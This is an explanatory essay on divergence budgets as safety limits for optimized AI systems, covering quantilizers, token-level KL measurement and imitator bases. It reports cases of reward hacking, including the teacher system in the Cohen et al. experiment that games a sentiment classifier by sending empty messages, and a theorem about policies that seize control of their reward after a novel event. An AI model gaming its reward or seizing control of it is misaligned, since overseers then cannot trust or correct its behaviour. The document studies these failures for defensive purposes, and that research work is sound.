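# Choosing the outcome space for divergence budgets on AI outputs and plans

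## What a divergence budget limits and what it promises

A divergence budget is an upper limit on how far the behaviour of an optimized AI system may drift from that of a trusted one. It treats each behaviour as a probability distribution over the things a system might do, and a divergence is a single number for how different the two distributions are. Developers already use limits of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of training chat models on human ratings, the objective includes a penalty for divergence from the model as it was before that stage of training. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of this penalty is to limit the consequences of errors in the learned reward.

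Whoever sets a budget first has to choose the outcome space, the set that the distributions range over. The outcomes could be tokens (the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time), meanings, actions, steps of a plan, or states of the world that the system's behaviour leads to. The same system can look almost identical to the trusted source in one of these spaces and very different in another.

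Suppose a furniture shop wants an AI system to answer complaints about late deliveries. A careful clerk has answered them for years, and her habits are the base distribution, which the shop trusts and measures departures from. The shop then trains the system on ratings from customers, who like refunds but also like promises the shop cannot keep.

| Reply | Clerk | Optimized system |
|---|---|---|
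| Explain the delay | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Offer a new delivery date | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Offer a refund | 0.099 | 0.38 |
| Promise something the shop cannot honour | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The last row is the harm event, the set of outcomes the budget is meant to keep rare, and it has become twenty times as likely. Whether a budget would have stopped this depends a good deal on which divergence the shop picked.

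### Three divergences

A policy is a rule that fixes how likely each outcome is. P₀(x) is the base probability of an outcome x, and P(x) is its probability under the optimized policy. Everything below depends on the ratio P(x)/P₀(x).

- KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under the optimized distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio: Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/P₀(x)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.
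- Maximum divergence is the largest value of ln(P(x)/P₀(x)) over all outcomes, also in nats.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average, under the optimized distribution, of the ratio minus one: Σ P(x) · (P(x)/P₀(x) − 1). It has no unit.

For the shop's system, the KL divergence is 0.36 nats, the maximum divergence is 3.00 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 1.31. The maximum divergence is ln 20 and depends only on the false promises. They account for 0.38 of the chi-squared divergence but only 0.06 nats of the KL divergence, where the shift towards refunds contributes far more. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so an outcome that becomes a million times likelier adds only about 14 nats per unit of its new probability. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so the same outcome adds about a million per unit.

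All three belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Each Rényi divergence has an order α, and its value never decreases as α rises. KL is the limit as α approaches 1, and maximum divergence is the limit as α goes to infinity. At order 2, the Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + C), where C is the chi-squared divergence. A limit of 10 nats on the maximum divergence therefore also limits KL to 10 nats, but a limit on KL does not limit the maximum divergence.

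What a budget limits also depends on the direction of the KL. The KL above is averaged under the optimized distribution, but some training methods use the reverse, which is averaged under the base distribution. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) points out that the reverse form penalizes a policy for dropping things the base used to do. A generous reverse-KL budget gives little protection against new harms. With a budget of ten nats, a policy could commit a harm more than 99.99% of the time even if its probability under the base distribution is one in a million, because the average gives that outcome so little weight.

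### Grouping outcomes never raises a divergence

A coarse-graining is a map that groups detailed outcomes into classes, such as many wordings into one meaning. By the data-processing inequality, no coarse-graining can increase any of the three divergences. Most of the mathematics that follows relies on this fact.

The proof compares the probability of a class A under the optimized policy, which is the sum of P(x) over its members, with its base probability, which is the sum of P₀(x). The ratio of these sums is a weighted average of the members' own ratios P(x)/P₀(x), with weights P₀(x)/P₀(A). An average cannot exceed its largest term, so grouping outcomes into classes cannot increase maximum divergence. KL and chi-squared both have the form Σ P₀(x) · f(ratio), where f(r) is r ln r for KL and r² − 1 for chi-squared. Both functions are convex (they curve upwards), so f of an average is at most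 the average of f, by Jensen's inequality. Each class therefore contributes no more than its members did separately, and summing over the classes shows that grouping cannot increase KL or chi-squared either.

Grouping outcomes into classes leaves the divergence unchanged only when, within each class, every outcome has the same ratio of optimized-policy probability to base probability. This holds when the optimized policy changes how likely a class is but keeps the base's proportions within it. The grouped divergence misses any change to those proportions.

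### How much harm each budget still allows

Let h be the base probability of the harm event and p its probability under the optimized policy. The harm cap is the worst case, the highest p that any policy within the budget could have. Most policies within the budget have a much lower p, and an optimizer approaches the cap only if something in its reward favors the harm event. But the budget exists because nobody is sure what the reward favors, so the worst case is the relevant number.

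With a maximum-divergence budget of B nats, no outcome becomes more than e^B times as likely as it is under the baseline. Summing over the harmful outcomes shows that their total probability, p, is at most e^B · h, where h is their total probability under the baseline.

For KL, group everything into two classes, harm and no harm. By the data-processing inequality the two-class divergence is within the budget as well:

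p · ln(p/h) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)) ≤ B

Now split the logarithms. The part p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) never drops below −ln 2, its value at p = ½. The part (1 − p) · ln(1/(1 − h)) is never negative. What remains is p · ln(1/h) − ln 2 ≤ B, which gives

p ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/h).

For a chi-squared budget C, the same grouping gives a simpler bound. The two-class divergence is exactly (p − h)² / (h(1 − h)), so p ≤ h + √(C · h · (1 − h)).

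Put in a harm that the base commits once in a million times, h = 10⁻⁶:

| Budget | Harm cap | Budget that would hold harm to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL, 10 nats | about 0.76 | 0.082 nats |
| Chi-squared, 10 | about 0.003 | 100 |
| Maximum divergence, 10 nats | about 0.022 | 9.2 nats |

The KL formula gives 0.77, slightly above the 0.76 found by solving the two-class inequality numerically. The gap is serious for small budgets, because the ln 2 term keeps the formula's result at or above 0.05 at this h. For a tight KL budget, it is better to solve the inequality directly. The chi-squared row is on a different scale from the other two. The fair comparison is 10 nats of order-2 Rényi divergence, which corresponds to a chi-squared budget of about 22,000 and a harm cap of 0.15.

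So ten nats of KL permit a policy that commits the one-in-a-million harm three times out of four. Making the harm a million times rarer in the base, with h falling from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², only halves the KL cap, to 0.39, but lowers the maximum-divergence cap a million-fold. Russo proves the general result that, under a fixed budget, the highest probability a policy can give an action with base probability δ scales as 1/ln(1/δ) for KL and as √δ for chi-squared.

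The harm's probability, h, is measured under the budget's base distribution, which in practice is often a trained imitation of the careful human, since nobody has the human's true distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines Bayesian imitators, which average over many hypotheses about how the human behaves. Such an imitator keeps some probability on strange behaviour that has not been ruled out, and an optimizer can exploit this. A KL limit to the imitator is therefore weaker than the same limit to the human. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action only as much probability as it can be confident of. With a suitable setting, a KL limit to this imitator is at least as strong as a limit to the human. However, sometimes no policy is close to the pessimistic imitator, and the system then has to ask a person for help.

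### When the reward error has a heavy tail

KL's weakness towards rare events gets worse when the reward for a rare event can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues split the reward that the optimizer sees into true utility plus an error, and ask what a KL penalty guarantees. The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become improbable. A light tail falls off at least as fast as some exponential, while a heavy tail falls off more slowly than every exponential.

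Their first theorem states that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, any target M however large, and any KL budget however small, some policy within the budget has average reward above M. One such policy raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. This increases the average reward by roughly c or more. The policy's KL divergence from the base policy is about (c/t) · ln(1/tail), where "tail" is the base probability of exceeding t. Because the tail is heavy, ln(1/tail) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

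Suppose the base probability of a reward above t is t⁻³ for t above 1, so the average reward is 1.5. Rewards above one million then have base probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand has an average reward above 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.034 nats. A second policy that raises the probability of rewards above one billion to one in a million has about the same average, with a KL divergence of about 0.00005 nats. From the first policy to the second, the maximum divergence rises from 35 nats to 48 and the chi-squared divergence from 10¹² to 10¹⁵, so a modest budget on either would block both policies. If the base reward has a finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a chi-squared budget C limits the rise in average reward to √(C × variance). In this example, a budget of 10 allows a rise of at most 2.7.

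Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. Their construction raises the probability of every text above the reward threshold by the same factor, so the divergence over whole texts equals the divergence over rewards. This is the equality case of the data-processing inequality, in which grouping texts by reward loses none of the divergence. If the heavy tail comes from error and true utility is light-tailed, the average reward can grow without bound while true utility ends up no better than the base policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

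The theorem shows that such policies exist within the budget, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. They also show that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without bound. The independence assumption is important. In one of their examples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but it is largest for mediocre outputs, so strong selection on reward picks out mediocre outputs.

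They also tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 random token sequences and, for Starling, 16,000 sequences that a Llama chat model had written. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. The best sequence found in an adversarial search scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but only weakly so about others. Both models are small by present standards, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error without proving it.

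Zhang and colleagues ask which divergence would work. They study rewards whose tail falls off like exp(−t^θ), where θ below 1 means a heavy tail, and prove that a Rényi budget of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite where a KL budget does not. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did, both with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and under attacks that search for high-scoring token strings. Because those tests build in the heavy tail on purpose, they are better evidence that higher orders help than that heavy tails are common. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tests ordinary reward hacking, where a system scores well on a flawed reward by doing something its designers did not want. Across five environments, a chi-squared penalty often prevented it better than a KL penalty did.

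### Quantilizers

The most direct way to respect a maximum-divergence budget is to use a quantilizer, an agent that Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer takes a base distribution, a utility function and a fraction q. It ranks the outcomes by utility, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from what it kept. With q = 0.1, the shop's system would pick at random from the tenth of the clerk's replies that customers rate highest. At q = 1, it imitates the clerk. As q goes to zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer restricted to replies the clerk might conceivably write.

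*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves the central property, that no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Outcomes above the cutoff get probability P₀(x)/q, and those below it get zero. The one outcome on the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most P₀(x)/q because this outcome and those above it together make up at least a fraction q of the base distribution. So the maximum divergence is at most ln(1/q).

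The guarantee on costs follows in a line. Let cost(x) be any cost that is never negative. Then the quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ P(x) · cost(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P₀(x) · cost(x),

which is 1/q times the base's expected cost. As MIRI's *New paper*, its announcement of Taylor's result, puts the numbers, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much as the base in expectation and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Set the cost to 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and a harm with base probability 10⁻⁶ has a cap of 10⁻⁵ at q = 0.1.

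When the cutoff falls cleanly between outcomes, every outcome the quantilizer can pick has the same ratio, 1/q, so its KL divergence is also ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. But another policy within a KL budget of 2.3 nats could cause the one-in-a-million harm 20% of the time, about 20,000 times the quantilizer's cap. The quantilizer's safety comes from the limit on every ratio, so measuring 2.3 nats of KL on another system doesn't show that it is as safe as a 0.1-quantilizer.

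A developer can get a similar limit with little effort by drawing n samples from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest utility. An outcome can be selected only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability, so ten samples give the tenfold limit.

Within that limit, the quantilizer is also the most useful policy. If no ratio may exceed 1/q, the way to the highest expected utility is to raise the best outcome to its limit, then the next best, and so on down until the probability runs out, and this is what a quantilizer does. Taylor's optimality result is stronger, and Carey's restatement brings out the condition it needs. Carey splits true performance into the explicit reward that the designers wrote down and an implicit reward that they left out, and assumes that under the base distribution the implicit reward averages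 at least −k. Suppose the implicit reward can never exceed some level c. Then the quantilizer's true performance is at least

(its explicit reward) − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q,

and no other strategy can guarantee more. For any strategy that puts probability on something the base never does, the guaranteed performance has no floor at all.

The guarantee depends on the implicit reward having a ceiling. Suppose that in 1% of cases the clerk makes a phone call that rescues a customer relationship worth 1,000, and in another 1% she makes a slip that loses 1,000. The implicit reward averages zero, so the base looks harmless. But the phone calls earn no rating, while the slips happen to please customers and rank in the top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer drops the calls and makes the slip 10% of the time, for an average loss of 100 per case. The tenfold limit on the slip still holds, but a base that does fine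 on average no longer ensures that the quantilizer does nearly as well, because the base's hidden benefits had been offsetting its hidden harms. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has neither a ceiling nor a floor, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If it has a floor but no ceiling, either imitation or plain maximization guarantees more than a quantilizer.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control tasks with human demonstrations and a deliberately flawed reward. They beat the reward maximizer on true performance in all three. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better in one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The clear win came in a task where the theory gives no guarantee, while the task that met the condition on implicit reward was one of the two where they did worse. That task had only 380 demonstrations, so even the top tenth contains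 just 38, and learning errors may well have outweighed the theoretical advantage. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and Carey's results do not contradict that.

MIRI notes that everything depends on the choice of base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Over many steps, the 1/q factors from each step multiply. Limiting harm also does not make the reward informative. Kwa and colleagues analyse an optimizer that samples from the base subject to reward above a threshold, which is effectively a quantilizer. When the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, true utility returns to the base's average as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer then takes on more risk without gaining any true utility over the base.

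### Five outcome spaces and two consequences

Nothing so far depended on what the outcomes are. The shop's table listed four kinds of reply, but the clerk never chose from a menu of four. She typed words. If the system can also operate the shop's software, there are at least five things its distribution could range over:

- tokens: the exact string that the system produces;
- meanings: what the string conveys, so that "we'll refund you in full" and "you will get all your money back" count as one outcome;
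- actions: what the software executes, such as a refund of a certain sum to a certain account;
- plan steps: larger units such as "check the warehouse" or "compensate the customer";
- world states: the predicted situation afterwards, including who has the money and whether the sofa arrived.

Several of these are groupings of others. Many strings share a meaning, many strings trigger the same software command, and many sequences of commands carry out the same plan step. World states are a little different, because the same action can lead to different states by chance, and predicting them takes a world model, a model of what actions lead to. The data-processing inequality survives this. Consider pairs of an action and a resulting state. If the same world model applies to both policies, the chance of the state given the action cancels out of the ratio, so the divergence over pairs equals the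 divergence over actions. Forgetting the action is then an ordinary grouping. (Whether anyone should trust the world model is a question of its own, and one on which proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI lean heavily.)

The first consequence is that the same policy has a smaller divergence in a coarser space. Suppose the clerk has 1,000 equally likely ways to phrase an apology and the system always uses the same one. The divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, over strings and zero over meanings. A budget of 5 nats would therefore forbid this harmless habit of style if measured over strings, but would leave room for real changes in what the system tells people if measured over meanings. A number of nats means little unless the reader knows which space it refers to. A policy within budget over strings is also within the same budget over meanings, but a policy within budget over meanings may exceed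 it over strings.

The second consequence is that the harm cap only works if no class in the chosen space mixes harmful and harmless outcomes, because all three formulas take h to be the base probability of a set of outcomes in that space. Suppose the shop budgets over actions but records every bank transfer as one action, "pay a supplier". The clerk does this in 20% of cases, and almost never to a fraudster's account. A system that also pays in 20% of cases, but always to the fraudster, has zero divergence, so every budget admits it even though its probability of harm is 0.2.

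We can still compute a valid cap in such a space by counting every class that contains any harmful outcome as harm. Here that would make h = 0.2 instead of one in a million or so, and the resulting cap would be correct but too high to be useful. Mixing harmful and harmless outcomes in a class does damage when the system can choose between them. If chance decides which outcome in the class occurs, and the system has no influence over it, then the class has the same expected harm under both policies, and the maximum-divergence limit still applies to that harm. For example, a lorry might break down on one delivery in a thousand regardless of who booked it.

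The natural choice is the coarsest outcome space in which the harm is still visible. For a given budget and a given h, the harm cap is the same in every space where the harm is visible, because the worst policy multiplies the probability of every harmful outcome by the same factor, which uses the same amount of divergence however finely those outcomes are divided. But the budget blocks less harmless behaviour in a coarser space.

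The objection to that rule is that it assumes somebody has already identified the harm. A maximum-divergence budget over strings limits every set of strings at once, including harmful ones that nobody thought of. Each merger of outcomes gives up some of that protection and relies on a classifier or world model to determine correctly that the outcomes are equivalent. A shop that fears only false promises can budget over meanings and leave the wording unrestricted, but one that doesn't know which harms to expect has a reason to budget over strings, even though doing so blocks some phrasings.

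## Setting a budget over tokens

Strings are also the outcomes whose divergence a developer can measure most easily. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log ratio between two models for a text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, state the resulting rule for KL as a sum over positions t:

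KL(whole text) = Σₜ E[ KL between the two next-token distributions at t, given the text so far ]

The average E runs over beginnings that the optimized model wrote, and averaging over different beginnings can change the total considerably. Suppose the furniture shop's clerk opens 1% of her replies with "As a gesture of goodwill". After that opening, she offers a refund 1% of the time and a voucher otherwise. The optimized system always uses that opening and always offers the refund. If the opening and the offer count as one token each, each contributes ln 100 = 4.6 nats, for a total of 9.2. Averaging over the clerk's replies instead would give only about 4.65 nats, because 99% of her replies never reach the point where the second difference appears.

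### Measuring it in practice

Nobody can add up every possible string, since there are infinitely many. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give a practical recipe:

1. Let the optimized model write several replies to each of a set of prompts.
2. At every position, give the text so far to both models and compute the exact KL between their two next-token distributions.
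3. Add these values up over each reply, then average over replies and prompts.

A cruder method uses only the log ratios of the tokens that the model picked. Its estimates are right on average, but they are noisy and can be negative, even though the divergence itself never is. Amini and colleagues prove that their method is also right on average and never noisier. In a test on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews, its estimates varied much less.

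In a conversation, only the tokens the system writes count toward the budget. The customer's messages depend on what the system wrote, but given the same history they are equally likely whichever model writes the shop's side, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio.

The recipe needs a copy of the base model and enough memory to run it, but no classifier to decide which texts mean the same thing and no world model to predict what a text will lead to. Sometimes there is not enough memory for the copy. *Aryabhata 2*, a 2026 report on training a model for science and maths questions, dropped the comparison with a base model because the two models together did not fit on the two H100 processors available.

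Maximum divergence is harder to measure, because the text with the largest ratio may never appear in a sample. However, a developer can enforce a limit on it while the system writes. The developer keeps a running total of the log ratios and, at each position, prevents the system from raising any token's probability above the base's by more than the remaining budget allows. No finished text can then exceed the budget, and the system can always continue, because copying the base adds nothing to the total.

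Two problems affect the numbers. The first is that several token sequences can spell the same string. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "thanks", but the model could also produce the word as "tha", "n" and "ks". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu et al., 2025) counts hundreds of encodings for "Hello, world". The training text contains only one of them, the canonical encoding, but models assign some probability to the others too. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its encodings.

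By the data-processing inequality, a budget over token sequences is at least as strict as the same budget over strings, so it errs on the safe side. But it can also count differences in how a system tokenizes the same text, which no reader would see. If the base model uses a different tokenizer from the optimized model, the developer has to compare strings. Counting only a string's canonical encoding then underestimates its probability. The ratio of optimized to base probability comes out too high if the underestimate is in the base model's probability, and too low if it is in the optimized model's.

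The other problem is numerical. Developers often use one program to generate text and another to train the model. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Measured as a ratio, the difference was largest for improbable tokens. This matters for a safety budget because rare harms often begin with such tokens.

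### What the sum charges too much and too little for

Suppose a letter has twenty sentences, and the clerk has eight equally likely ways to word each of them. A system that always picks the same wording uses ln 8 nats of the budget per sentence, or 20 ln 8 = 41.6 nats in all, even though the substance of the letter is unchanged.

Now suppose the letter contains the account number for a payment. The base writes the right number 999 times in 1,000, and the other time it copies a fraudster's number from a forged invoice earlier in the conversation. A system that always writes the fraudster's number uses ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of the budget. Nearly all of this falls on the first digit where the two numbers differ, because once the base has started copying the wrong number, it will probably finish it.

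| Change to a 500-token letter | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed wording for each of 20 sentences | 41.6 nats | 0.083 nats |
| The fraudster's account number | 6.9 nats | 0.014 nats |

A total budget that allows the harmless style is also large enough for six such swaps. As a maximum-divergence budget, 41.6 nats would allow some texts to become about 10¹⁸ times as likely. A total KL budget of 5 nats rules out a system that always swaps the number, but allows one that swaps it in 75% of letters. So the developer must choose between blocking many stylistic habits and leaving room for a serious harm.

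A per-token average makes this worse. With a limit of 0.02 nats per token, the fraudulent letter passes and the stylistically rigid one fails. The total allowance also grows with length. The same limit permits 100 nats over 5,000 tokens, and the system can use all of them on one sentence if the rest of the text follows the base.

*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, uses this kind of average, dividing its KL penalty by the length of the text. The stated aims are to prevent degraded language, drift in format and "exploitative outputs". An average seems well suited to the first two, which spread over a whole text, but poorly suited to an exploit that takes a single line.

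*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in training, even when the penalty is a plain sum. It distinguishes between writing long stretches of text and making the short decisions between them. The penalty for changing how the model writes a stretch is proportional to the stretch's length, while the penalty for changing a decision is roughly constant. The KL term therefore does little to keep training from changing the decisions. The argument is about how models learn to check their own reasoning, but it applies equally to a decision to pay the wrong person.

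Length is also a problem for a limit on the probability of a single text. If a typical token has probability one half, an ordinary text of 20 tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and one of 500 tokens about 10⁻¹⁵¹. A fixed cutoff would exclude every long text, good or bad. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a length-relative limit instead. Its search tool, BOA, searches for unsafe actions an AI agent could take, and considers a sequence of n tokens only if its probability is at least ε times the average probability of the agent's first n tokens. Again, only the tokens that the model writes count.

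This is a limit on what one model could plausibly write, so it does not measure how far training has moved the model from its base. But unlike a per-token average, it does not dilute a single error in a long text. Replacing the right account number with a wrong one makes the letter about 1,000 times less probable, whether it has 50 tokens or 5,000.

The choice of average is a weakness, though, because a few very predictable texts dominate an average of probabilities. If a model picks one token with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1 at every position, an ordinary 500-token text from it is about 10²⁷ times less probable than the average, so any reasonable ε would exclude it. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would avoid this.

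### A test with total budgets of 10 and 20 nats

The fullest test of a total budget over tokens comes from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), in which Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell trained a system to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, and it also played the student. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

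They first tried the usual method, a constant penalty per token, but it failed. Once the system found a strategy with high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the system from learning anything. So they built the budget into the network. At each token, the network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's proposed distribution with the base's until the divergence matched that amount. The program then subtracted the chosen token's log ratio from the remaining budget. They ran three systems with 20 nats per episode and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

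The systems drifted towards sending empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to draw an empty message from the student, which the classifier rates as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty exchanges are also short, so more of them fit into an episode. With 20 nats, the system used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, then continued it with almost no further divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee the silence, but the system used nearly all of it trying to establish the silence, with moderate success.

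Continuing the silence adds little to the total divergence because the sum compares the two models' predictions given the text so far. Mixtral rarely starts a conversation in which nobody speaks. After several empty messages, though, it also predicts another empty message, so from then on the divergence per token is close to zero.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

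| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base against 10 nats | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| Base against 20 nats | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the systems on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of each episode came after the switch, even though a lower average might suggest behaviour closer to the base. They conclude that developers should consider total divergence. That fits the account-number example, where a longer letter lowers only the average.

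The experiment is modest evidence about safety. The harm is a rude teacher, the models are old, the judge was a weak model, and only one reward with one obvious flaw was tested. But it shows convincingly that a budget of 10 nats over a whole conversation, which sounds tight, still allows a policy that ruins the conversation.

### Staying close to an imitator

If a system does something in every conversation while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral, Mixtral must do the same thing at least once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations such a model imitates has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with nothing. If they are right, the system in the experiment was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people Mixtral imitates, which matters when choosing the base.

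This is possible because KL has no triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not limit the third. Suppose the clerk never pays a forged invoice, and her imitator pays one time in 1,000. The clerk's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats, which is excellent by the usual standard for imitators. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the clerk, because it sometimes pays forged invoices and she never does. Safety depends on keeping the system's divergence from the clerk small, and training an imitator does not ensure this because it reduces the clerk's divergence from the imitator.

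Their main theorem says that an ideal imitator has this problem in its most dangerous form whenever something happens for the first time. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of careful prediction. It considers every program that could be producing the human's behaviour and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Let E be a kind of event that has never happened while the imitator was learning. For every program that predicts the humans, there is a longer twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and pursues high reward afterwards.
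2. The twin needs extra code to describe E, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a constant amount to tie these together. Call the extra length Δ bits.
3. Since E has never happened, both programs have predicted everything equally well, and no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The twin keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives each course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits.

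If E and the reward are simple enough that Δ is 30 bits, a budget of 20.8 nats allows a policy with nearly the highest reward possible, however carefully the humans behaved. The policy can save its whole budget by copying the imitator until E happens. Because step 4 limits every ratio, the policy also fits a maximum-divergence budget of 20.8 nats. Maximum divergence gives a much lower harm cap than KL, but the cap is a multiple of the harm's base probability, which the imitator's uncertainty has raised here.

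More data does not help much. As data accumulates, the simplest first-time events have already happened, so the next one takes more bits to describe. But the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, because reaching a certain step for the first time counts as an event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

No real system runs Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute, and the theorem gives no figure for the constant in Δ. The theorem is also alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward. The experiment supports part of the argument, since Mixtral kept giving some probability to a simple pattern and training exploited this. Cohen and colleagues point out that it did not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple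 in general.

Their remedy, the pessimistic imitator, ranks its hypotheses about the human by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. It then gives every action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. Take three hypotheses with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α = 0.2. The third falls just short, since 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.0. The other two disagree a little:

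| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the usual supplier | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hold the payment | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Pay the forged invoice | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.80, and with the remaining probability of 0.20 the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the human is among the kept hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so a KL limit to the imitator is at least as strong as a KL limit to the human. In particular, the imitator gives zero probability to any action the human would never take. If the true description was among the initial hypotheses, a small enough α makes the probability that it always stays in the set as close to 1 as desired. Requests for help become rare in the long run, because the cubes of their probabilities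 have a finite sum over all time.

Nobody has yet built a practical version for language models. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every serious possibility. They also accept that a system held this close to human behaviour may never perform as well as it otherwise could.

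### KL penalties in current training

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base model, but that is no longer a safe generalization. In 2025 and 2026, use of the penalty depends largely on where the reward comes from.

The penalty is still standard when the reward is a model trained on human ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the learned reward contains errors. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the text, while the penalty applies to every token.

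Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths or coding. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, calls leaving it out "common practice" and says that this allows freer updates and led to neither over-optimization nor unstable training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without the penalty, and describes it as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad reward without repairing the reward. But these reports are weak evidence that dropping the penalty is safe, because stable training and good scores reveal little about an event that happens once in a million texts.

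Others still want the KL penalty, mostly for reasons unrelated to rare harms. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) calls removing it "often unwise", because training with sparse rewards and no constraint often ends in incoherent text, but also says that the penalty holds a model back when the task calls for a large change. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO, a common training method, got worse over time without the penalty when the reward came only at the end. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept a KL term and corrected a bias in how GRPO estimates it. The way the KL term is estimated affects the result. When *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the versions whose KL term gave unbiased gradients always did better than the biased one.

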